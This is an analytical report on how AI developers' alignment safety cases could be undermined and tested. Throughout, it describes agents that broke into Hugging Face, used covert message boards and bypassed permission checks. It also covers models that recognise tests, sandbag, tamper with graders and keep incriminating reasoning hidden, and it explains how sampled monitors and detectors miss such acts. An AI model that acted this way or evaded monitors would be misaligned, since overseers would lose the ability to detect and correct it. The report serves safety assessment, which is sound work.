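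Much of this difficulty comes from the definition of misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation", which can be present even if nobody can observe it. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it. Anthropic adds that this understanding may require tools that do not exist yet. The definition is sensible, but it would make a poor revocation trigger because nobody has the full understanding it requires.

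Anthropic also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would show up across many kinds of input, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. It considers severe, undetected pervasive misalignment very unlikely and is less confident about the context-dependent kind. Mowshowitz objects that the context could be that the model is confident it is not in training or in a test. That condition looks narrow to a tester but would include most real work.

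The Hugging Face break-in shows how much a model's behavior can depend on test conditions. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents mainly responsible for the break-in were also allowed an unusually large amount of reasoning. When OpenAI later reran such tasks with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. A tester who used only solvable tasks, or only the product's normal settings, could honestly have reported that the model behaved fairly well.

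### Tests that the model recognises

Suppose the developer of the coding model promises to withdraw its claim if testing finds misaligned behaviour. If the model has a hidden aim and can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, it can produce the same results as a model with no such aim. Evaluation awareness therefore undercuts the developer's evidence and keeps the promised defeater from being triggered.

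A model that recognises only some tests is easier to catch than one that recognises them all, but how much easier depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose a model with a hidden aim misbehaves in 1% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the runs it does. If it recognised none of 1,000 runs, it would almost certainly misbehave at least once. If it recognised a random 90% of them, that chance would fall to 63%, and the developer could restore near-certainty by running 10,000 tests. But recognition is unlikely to be random. If some feature of a test's design reveals that it is a test, the model may recognise it in every run, and repeating the test would not help. An average recognition rate doesn't show whether recognition is random or concentrated in particular tests.

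Some models clearly reason about how someone will judge them. During ExploitGym, some agents found the research paper and public code behind the test and concluded that the right answer was not enough, because the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer, though this did not raise their score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a milder sign from February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview. The model began to address notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and Anthropic discarded three days of training partly for this reason.

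A model can also mistake real systems for a test. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic suspects that they explained away evidence that the systems were real. Such mistakes make it harder to decide whether a defeater has occurred, because a developer could dismiss the bad behaviour by arguing that the model thought nothing was at stake. If the developer also cites good behaviour in tests as evidence of alignment, no test result can count against its alignment claim. Anthropic instead treated the models' recklessness and motivated reasoning as alignment failures, while acknowledging that the set-up had contributed.

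Anthropic argued in its August report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. His argument is stronger. An aligned model will behave much the same whether or not it recognises a test, so experiments on aligned models may show a small effect. The developer needs to know how large the effect is on a misaligned model.

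Tests still find a lot of bad behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe models that, in simulated work, covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore worth taking seriously, even though good behaviour is much weaker evidence of alignment.

### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

A developer can try to avoid the problem by arguing that a model could not do serious harm even if it had a hidden aim. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relies partly on this kind of argument, supporting its alignment assessment with a separate claim that the model is unable to undermine the assessment. A safety case on scheming that Google DeepMind published in 2025 centres on inability.

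*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that the case has two steps. The first is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. In the second, Google DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both steps hold, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

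Some defeaters are easier to observe because a model that completes a hard stealth task has shown that it can. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may have failed on purpose, and the reviewers note that Google DeepMind offered no proof that the model had not. This is a modest concern for a weak model, since a model that is bad at deception is probably also bad at feigning incompetence. That argument weakens as models improve.

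The "at least one" in the second step causes a subtler problem. If Gemini turned out to have situational awareness, the case would still formally hold because Gemini lacks stealth. But situational awareness would help a model recognise the stealth tests and fail them deliberately. If one half of the argument fails, the evidence for the other half is therefore weaker, and a developer who treated the halves as independent would miss this.

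The six external reviewers, who published in April 2026, asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use.

They also disputed the first step. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Each incident took a single change that got past ordinary controls without any stealth. These were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would have got away with it, but they suggest that a model could fail every stealth test and still do great damage.

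The reviewers found no adequate conditions for reopening the case. Google DeepMind expected the case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. The reviewers wanted the company to name triggers such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment, and to state the model versions and uses beyond which the case would lapse. Without these, they warned, even a well-built case "degrades silently". The danger is greater than in most industries because the case depends on the model lacking abilities that the developer is trying to build. These include planning and understanding other minds, which make a model more useful but also help it deceive.

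Google DeepMind itself listed several defeaters, which is more than most developers have published, but it did not estimate the risk they left open or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to approve Gemini or meant it only as research. They judged the case as though a deployment depended on it, which is a demanding standard for a research paper.

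Barrett and colleagues tried to build on the case in their August 2026 study of a fictional robotics company. They withdrew its assurance about human oversight and developed their own argument about checking the model's code. The difficulties they identify include that the model may become more capable during the period the claim covers, and that an attack on the safety checks themselves could lead to harm. Moving the argument from ability to oversight does not remove the doubt about tests, because the company would still need to know whether a model that behaved well in its trials had recognised them as trials.

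### Eleven months without a record

Sometimes a defeater is hard to observe because the developer's own monitoring tools fail. Anthropic disclosed an example in its August Risk Report, though it involved a safeguard against misuse, not a model's alignment. Anthropic uses automated filters that read conversations to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the log of what the filters would have flagged.

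Suppose Anthropic had promised to reopen its safety case if the filters flagged more than 100 conversations on these platforms in a month. The count would have stayed at zero whatever the contractors did, and zero would have looked like good news. In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic published a report that overlooked these platforms and rated the relevant risk "very low". Anthropic has since revised that rating to "low".

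Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it had kept the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 were deliberate attempts to probe the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

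Another incident in the same report does bear on alignment. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic learned of the incident only from the damage. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A defeater that depended on the agent's intentions could not have been triggered, even if everyone had examined the damage.

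Where Anthropic did monitor its internal traffic, it often checked only a sample. One monitor covered a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools through the API. At a rate of 0.2%, a model would have to repeat an act about 350 times before the monitor had an even chance of checking one instance. Sampling can reveal repeated behavior but will usually miss a single act of sabotage. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

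### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face break-in

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work and important training runs. OpenAI confirms that its monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". So testing did not find the misbehaviour that happened during it. The score could not reveal the misbehaviour either, because OpenAI's grader did not check whether an agent had solved the task properly or cheated.

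People at the company did see parts of what was happening. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the test and the message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
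| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Security tests resumed after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents and then to the connection with Hugging Face |

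OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. Staff had seen strong evidence of misaligned behaviour six weeks before the break-in, so this was only partly a failure to look. They also needed to know that such evidence was a defeater, but nothing made them treat it as a reason to reconsider what the company believed about its models.

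OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may overstate how well they would catch something unfamiliar.

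Anthropic had a similar gap in its monitoring. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's own three incidents. Both companies had paid less attention to tests than to ordinary coding work, perhaps because tests seem to have no real consequences.

### What could still count against the claim

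Real use gives the most direct evidence, because the claim is about real use and a model has less reason to suspect a test. But the developer may see misbehaviour only after the harm, and may then be unable to tell a hidden aim from a mistake, as with the deleted jobs. If a product's instructions and safeguards suppress bad behaviour a hundredfold, a clean record in that product is evidence about the whole system, but much weaker evidence about the model. A developer cannot rely on that record when it runs the same model without those safeguards, as OpenAI did in ExploitGym.

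Reasoning text can show intentions that actions leave unclear. One agent in the Hugging Face incident wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. After OpenAI's investigation, the attack could not be called an innocent mistake. Such text is useful only while models write down what they are thinking. If a developer rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, the model may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic tries to avoid doing this, but found in 2026 that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. A model may also do some of its scheming without writing anything down, and Anthropic's definition explicitly covers this possibility.

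Developers can also look at a model's internal activity. OpenAI's new monitoring system begins with detectors that inspect this activity each time the model produces a token, which is a word or piece of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The detectors give a developer evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. But they respond to patterns their builders associate with misbehaviour, and a new kind of hidden aim may not produce those patterns. An alarm is also hard to interpret on its own. If a deception detector fires while the code looks fine, the developer may reasonably suspect that the detector is wrong.

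Researchers can check their methods on models they have deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic trained one on 80 real training tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with the code that scored it and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the security simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. The tests can therefore detect at least one kind of severe misalignment, which makes the public models' better results more informative. But score-chasing is easy to expose because it appears whenever a task offers a score, and the tests might miss a model with a less obvious aim. Another language model also simulated the results of every action, so the public models may have noticed that they were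 in a simulation. Researchers could avoid some of this artificiality by planting known failures in ordinary work.

If rewarded cheating can produce severe misalignment, as Anthropic's experiment suggests, a developer could also base a defeater on its training records. It could promise to suspend its claim if it found that training had rewarded cheating in more than a stated share of tasks, or had scored the model's reasoning text. Good behaviour in a test would not hide either fact. In spring 2026 Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its main training mix for problems ranging from cheating to simple misconfiguration, and removed them until it had fixed them. The right threshold is hard to set because the experiment used only faulty tasks, while most tasks in the ordinary mix are sound. The records are also imperfect, since Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed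 correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in training for longer.

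## How can an assessor tell from the wording whether a defeater could be called?

An assessor judges a safety case from outside the team that wrote it. The assessor can find many faults in a defeater without seeing any logs, using only the text, a few supporting documents and some colleagues' time. The assessor can look for missing details, compare the wording with an independent list of ways the claim could be false, ask several people to apply the defeater to invented scenarios, and try it on past incidents. Reviewers in safety engineering already look for gaps and draw up their own lists of doubts. The scenario test and the trial on past incidents are only proposals for AI developers' defeaters, though both borrow methods from other fields.

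The developer of the hypothetical coding model promised to withdraw its alignment claim "if credible evidence of serious misaligned behaviour emerges". Each check reveals a different fault in that wording.

### What the sentence leaves out

Researchers at Iowa State University designed *Defeater Cards* to prevent omissions. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, grouped under six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. A completed card records the claim being challenged, how someone discovered the problem, the event that triggers it, the component and conditions in which it arises, and how it is monitored.

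The researchers tried the card on a drone's collision-avoidance system and on a circuit built from DNA, and they published twelve more examples. They have not yet studied how other people use it, so nobody knows whether reviewers catch more faults with a card than without one. A completed card can also contain a bad argument. The drone card lists evasive manoeuvres delayed by more than 1.5 seconds as breaches of a two-second limit, but a delay of 1.6 seconds would not breach it.

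The card suits a doubt that somebody has already raised, so its "who" heading covers the people who found or reviewed the problem and their expertise. A revocation trigger concerns a future event, so it also needs someone who must report the event, someone to rule on it, a deadline and a consequence. The table applies this longer list to the developer's sentence and to the four-clause version suggested earlier.

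| Detail | Original sentence | Four-clause version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Only in general terms | Concealment, unauthorised access, worse conduct outside tests, missed reviews |
| Place | Missing | Tests and real work |
| Source of detection | Missing | Unmarked trials and a weekly sample of 500 sessions |
| Who must report | Missing | Anyone may, but nobody must |
| Who rules | Missing | An outside panel, but only for clause (d) |
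| Deadline | Missing | Two working days, with no starting point |
| Consequence | Withdraw the claim | Suspend the claim and any permission that rests on it |

The four-clause version is much fuller, but its deadline of two working days could run from when the model misbehaves or from when somebody finds out. If nobody finds out for six weeks, the developer has already missed the deadline on the first reading but still has two working days on the second.

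A developer can also fill a blank without adding information, for example by giving "routine monitoring" as the source of detection. The Iowa State researchers complain that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." An assessor should therefore ask for the document behind each entry, such as the list of systems the monitoring covers.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that 10% or fewer linked their claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions based on it. About 95% of the studies were journal articles, conference papers and preprints, and some were not about AI. A researcher who publishes a template has no running system to monitor, so the figure reflects what academics write better than what developers do internally.

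### Which dangers the wording includes

A defeater can be fully specified and still cover too few dangers. To estimate coverage, the assessor lists the ways the alignment claim could be false, then counts how many the developer's wording includes. It is best to write this list before reading the developer's, because a long, confidently worded list makes it harder to think of anything else.

Suppose an assessor lists twelve ways in which the coding model could be pursuing a hidden aim. The developer's sentence clearly includes four of them, such as disabling a monitor or copying itself to an outside server. It clearly leaves out three in which the model has not misbehaved yet, perhaps because it is waiting for wider access. The other five are small or deniable acts, such as doing slightly worse work on safety research, and they count only if someone considers them "serious". If all twelve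 are equally likely, coverage is between 4/12 and 9/12, or 33% to 75%, and the developer can decide after the event how many of the five to count.

The twelve will not be equally likely. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models act as a panel of experts to estimate probabilities, which would let others repeat the exercise. They also found it hard to produce credible numbers.

Nobody can list every danger, but two assessors who work separately can estimate how many they have missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose Ann lists 12 dangers, Ben lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Ben has found half of Ann's dangers. If he has also found half of all dangers, the total is about 20. Together they have listed 16, so about 4 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, since both will tend to overlook the same obscure possibilities.

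The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming used a version of this check. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, all six read the case alone and wrote down their doubts before any discussion. Their pooled notes already contained many of the problems they later developed over six weeks of structured work, and the more experienced reviewers spotted more. These notes were not fully independent of the developer, because the reviewers had just read its argument and the defeaters it included. For several later steps, such as tracing how harm could occur, they recommend that reviewers do their own analysis before looking at the developer's.

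An assessor who runs out of ideas can use *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) as a checklist. It sorts published defeaters into seven categories: logical fallacies, changes in operating context, weak evidence, faulty requirements, structural weaknesses, deliberate attack and uncertainty. Some of these defeaters apply well to AI. For example, one of the fallacies is arguing from ignorance, such as concluding that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. A developer makes the same mistake if it treats months of clean logs as proof that a model has no hidden aims.

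But the categories overlap, and they come from only six safety arguments in ten papers, on systems such as drones. The example of a deliberate attack is someone jamming a drone's communications. None of the categories would directly prompt an assessor to consider a system that is trying to pass its own tests. Gohar and colleagues themselves warn that fixed categories may limit people's imagination.

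Language models can add defeaters to the list. In *CoDefeater*, an earlier paper from the same group, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, and one for a drone's battery. Human analysts had written 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17, or about 14%. It also suggested five plausible defeaters that the drone's analysts had overlooked, including bird attacks.

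GPT-3.5 struggled with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption, though it is long out of date and current models would very probably do better. For CERN's protection system, for instance, it did not raise the possibility that the system was monitoring the wrong signal. The coding model's developer assumes that the model cannot recognise its tests, so a tool with this weakness could miss the most important defeater, which is that the model can recognise them. An assessor should also avoid using the model under review to look for defeaters, because it might leave out the dangers it poses.

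Some suggestions are nearly empty. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) used the model DeepSeek-R1 to review a safety case for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. One objection it generated was that certain testing logs might not support claims about both design and operation if they did not cover both, which is true of any log. Its output also departed from the format the researchers had set, which would be a nuisance for anyone trying to fill in cards automatically.

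Counting defeaters has a further weakness, which the Iowa State researchers call "defeater hacking". A team can make its case look robust by listing many minor defeaters and omitting the serious ones. An assessor who starts from an independent list, weighted by likelihood, is much harder to fool than one who counts the defeaters the developer has listed.

### Whether people agree on what counts

Even if the wording covers the right dangers, people may disagree about whether it applies to a particular event. An assessor can test this by writing short scenarios and asking several people to judge independently whether each one would trigger the defeater. The flaw that the coding model planted in its third week would make a good scenario, because raters would probably disagree about whether the developer's sentence covers it.

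The percentage of scenarios on which raters agree makes the wording look clearer than it is, because people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of scenarios on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "tripped". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

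Suppose two raters agree on 30 of 40 scenarios, so pₒ is 0.75, and each answers "tripped" half the time. By chance, both would answer "tripped" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of scenarios and "not tripped" in another 25%, so pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. With only 40 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.23 to 0.77.

The choice of scenarios affects the result, and an assessor learns more from scenarios close to the defeater's threshold. If most of them are obviously harmless, two raters might each answer "tripped" in only 4 of 40 and agree on 36. They would have 90% agreement, but the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) would be 0.82, so kappa would be only 0.44.

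Experts can agree much less than this. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for a car's cruise control and for the CERN collider. The experts scored how well each defeater identified a flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. At the lowest kappa, the experts agreed on 42 of 75 scores, and about 43 agreements would be expected by chance. Judging the quality of a defeater may be harder than deciding whether an event meets its wording, but the result is still a reason not to rely on one expert's opinion.

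For larger groups of raters, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each scenario as 4x(1 − x), where x is the average judgment that the rule allows what happened. For a defeater, x would be the share of raters who answer "tripped". An even split scores 1, a nine-to-one split scores 0.36 and a unanimous verdict scores 0. The average score over all the scenarios measures how ambiguous the wording is, but only relative to other wordings that the same raters have judged on the same scenarios.

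Language models can stand in for the human raters, which makes the test cheap to run. In a trial by Dong and colleagues on university speech policies, the models' scores correlated substantially with human raters' scores, but the study made this comparison in only that domain. Dong and colleagues also wrote some policies that sounded decisive but divided people in practice, and others that sounded vague but produced agreement. The scenario method distinguished the two kinds, but asking a language model how ambiguous each policy was did not. The wording "credible evidence of serious misaligned behaviour" also sounds fairly firm, but it is less clear when someone has to apply it.

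Some evidence suggests that unclear wording leads to disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal on prediction-market contracts, which resemble defeaters because they pay out if a stated event occurs. Language models scored the contracts for clarity. When a contract that later ended in dispute was compared with one that did not, the scores identified the disputed one about 75% of the time.

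Nobody appears to have published such a test of an AI developer's thresholds or defeaters. The closest work tests rules for how models should behave. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a panel of language models apply such rules to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. The panel's judgments became significantly more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules or told the models how to interpret them. A developer could use the same process to fix a defeater's wording before publishing it. OpenAI might have found the ambiguity in its framework this way, before it and the Midas Project interpreted the framework in opposite ways in their dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

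However, agreement alone is a poor goal, because raters would also agree on when a precise but narrow limit, like the one on disabled monitors, had been crossed. Raters from the developer's own team may also share a lenient reading, so an assessor should compare their answers with those of outsiders. Raters judging an imaginary scenario have no product to lose, while a developer making a real ruling may. Clear wording makes a wrong ruling easier to challenge, but it doesn't remove the temptation to make one.

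### Whether it would have tripped before

A developer may object that invented scenarios are unrealistic. An assessor can avoid this objection with a back-test, in which raters judge whether and when real incidents would have met the defeater's wording. The raters should see only what people knew at the time, since almost any incident looks serious afterwards.

OpenAI's staff noticed the message board about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Clause (a) of the four-clause version includes unauthorised channels, so that discovery would have triggered it. The coding-model developer's original sentence would have let a team argue until July that the evidence was not serious. The limit on disabled monitors would never have been triggered, because it applies only to the company's sabotage test.

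This comparison makes the four-clause version look better than it is, because that version was written with hindsight. Any developer could pass a back-test by adding a clause for each known incident, and the result would not show how the wording would handle the next incident.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has a similar weakness. It applies one proposed threshold to two models released in April 2026. The threshold requires extra safeguards if a model succeeds even once on a cyberattack test called TLO within a budget of 100 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both would have crossed it. Only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold at the time, so only the weaker model triggered its developer's rules. The comparison usefully shows inconsistency between companies, but the paper appeared after both results were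 known, so it is weak evidence that the proposed threshold is in the right place.

Assessors can guard against this by holding some incidents back. The developer would draft the wording using incidents up to a certain date, and the assessor would test it on later ones, or on incidents that companies had reported in confidence. Accidents from other industries can also help. Google DeepMind's reviewers, for example, used a faulty software update to challenge a premise. The assessor should also include harmless events, because otherwise a defeater that is triggered by every event would get a perfect score.

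Even a perfect back-test score means little if there are few incidents. A defeater that trips on all of six unseen incidents could still miss up to 39% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. Serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's wishes are still rare enough that six would be a respectable sample. Back-tests also include only incidents that somebody noticed. If a model has ever successfully hidden its aims, every back-test omits that case, which is the kind that a defeater for an alignment claim most needs to cover.

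## How can an assessor test whether the defeating event would be seen?

Back-tests omit failures that nobody noticed. An assessor can address this gap by planting a known instance of the defeating event, called a seeded failure, without revealing it to the people or programs that monitor for such events. The assessor then records whether they detect it, whether anyone reports it, whether the decision-maker rules that it counts, and how long each step takes.

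### A seeded test of the coding model

Under the four-clause version of its promise, the developer of the coding model must suspend its alignment claim if the model conceals something it did. To test whether anyone would notice, an assessor could edit the logs of 20 real work sessions so that each shows the model planting a small flaw in the code and leaving it out of its summary. The assessor would make harmless edits to another 20 sessions, to count false alarms and to prevent reviewers from spotting the planted flaws by traces of editing. Two or three people outside the review team, such as the head of security, would know which sessions were which and would keep the flawed code out of the company's products.

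Over the next few months, the assessor would slip all 40 sessions into the reviewers' weekly samples. Any report would go through the usual channels to whoever decides whether the defeater has tripped. The people in on the secret would step in only after that decision, just before the engineers lost their model. The results might look like this:

| Step | Planted flaws that got through the step | Typical time |
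|---|---|---|
| A reviewer notices the flaw or the omission | 15 of 20 | 4 working days |
| The reviewer reports it | 12 of 15 | 1 working day |
| Whoever makes the ruling decides that it counts | 9 of 12 | 6 working days |

In this example, only 9 of the 20 flaws (45%) would have triggered the defeater, after about 11 working days each. A developer with that result should at least stop citing the fact that the defeater hasn't been triggered as evidence. The breakdown also shows what to fix. Sharper reviewers might have noticed the five flaws that everyone missed, but better monitoring would not have helped with the other six. In three of those, a reviewer noticed something but didn't report it, and in the other three the ruling was wrong.

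Placing the sessions in the sample tests the reviewers but not the sampling. Engineers who run a million sessions a year run about 19,200 a week, so a weekly sample of 500 has only a 2.6% chance of including any particular session. The chance that a reviewer would both read and report the flaw from the model's third week is therefore about 1.6%. If the assessor hid the 20 flawed sessions among all the others and left the sampling to chance, the chance that at least one reached a reviewer would be 41%.

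The other clauses need different seeds. To test the clause on incomplete logs, the assessor could secretly delete parts of a few logs and see whether anyone reports the gaps. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. Anthropic would have discovered the problem almost immediately if someone had sent a forbidden test message on each platform every week and checked that the filters flagged it.

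Edited logs cannot test OpenAI's newer detectors, which read a model's internal activity, because an edited log has no matching activity behind it. To test these detectors, the assessor needs a model that really misbehaves. One option is to train a copy of the coding model to plant flaws and run it on a copy of the company's code.

### How many cases it takes

A seeded test measures a detector's sensitivity, s, which is the share of events it catches among those it examines. The chance of catching a real model also depends on p, the share of cases in which the model misbehaves, and n, the number of cases examined. For any one case, the chance that the model misbehaves and the detector catches it is ps. If the cases are independent, the chance of catching at least one event is:

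1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. A perfect detector that examines 1,000 sessions has only a 9.5% chance of detecting any misbehavior. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 sessions, or about 50,000 if the detector's sensitivity is 60%.

The coding model's reviewers read 26,000 sessions a year. In the invented test they noticed and reported 12 of 20 flaws, so their sensitivity, s, is about 60%. Over a year, they would have a 79% chance of catching a model that misbehaves in 1 session in 10,000, but only a 14% chance if it misbehaves in 1 in 100,000. The assessor can measure s by planting failures, but nobody knows p, the real model's rate of misbehaviour. The assessor can still use the test to estimate how rare the misbehaviour would have to be to go unnoticed. If these reviewers found no misbehaviour in a year, that would be reasonable evidence against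 any rate above about 1 in 5,200.

The estimate of s is uncertain. If reviewers catch all 20 seeded failures, the one-sided 95% lower bound on their sensitivity is about 86%, because reviewers with a true sensitivity of 86% would catch all 20 about one time in twenty. If they miss one, the bound falls to 78%. Reviewers would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with the same confidence that their sensitivity is at least 95%. These figures apply only to the kinds of failure the assessor planted. If reviewers catch every deleted file but no subtle flaw in the code, having them read more sessions will not reveal the subtle flaws.

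Software can read every session, but it produces false alarms. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had several models look for misbehaviour in agent logs that human reviewers had already labelled. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless logs, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Suppose software with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate read a million coding sessions, 100 of which contained misbehaviour. It would catch about 80 and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 600 would be real. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet for work that requires catching nearly every case.

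A second stage of review makes the alarms more manageable. After some Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. The known incidents worked much like seeded failures, but finding four out of four puts the lower bound on sensitivity at only 47%. Anthropic also knew what it was looking for when it designed the wider search.

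### Auditing games

Nobody appears to have published a test of this sort that was run at an AI developer from the planted event to the ruling. The nearest experiments are auditing games, in which researchers train a flaw into a model and ask other people, or a program, to find it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's main methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

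In an early auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue and conceal a hidden objective. Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) asked a team to work out which of five models were underperforming on purpose. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) tried Anthropic's own audit on models trained to sabotage the company. In the largest test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) had a program investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours.

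| Game | What the auditors could use | Planted flaws found | Sound models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, three teams | The model's weights and sample training data | 3 of 3 | None included |
| Marks and colleagues, one team | Messages to the model only | 0 of 1 | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Transcripts, prompting and internal activity | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
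| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | The same, plus further training of the models | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | About 2,100 automated test transcripts and a human reader | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat only | 35.5% of attempts | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best additional tool | 58.0% of attempts | None included |

These numbers are too small and too varied to give a general detection rate. Catching three saboteurs out of three, for example, puts the lower bound on sensitivity at only 37%. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate rates from ten models and one team of auditors.

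Access to the model's weights and training data mattered in the game by Marks and colleagues. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the team that had neither failed despite extensive efforts. When Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, it found that searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals mattered most for winning. An assessor of an ordinary model may find less in the data, because nobody will have deliberately put material there to teach the model its flaw.

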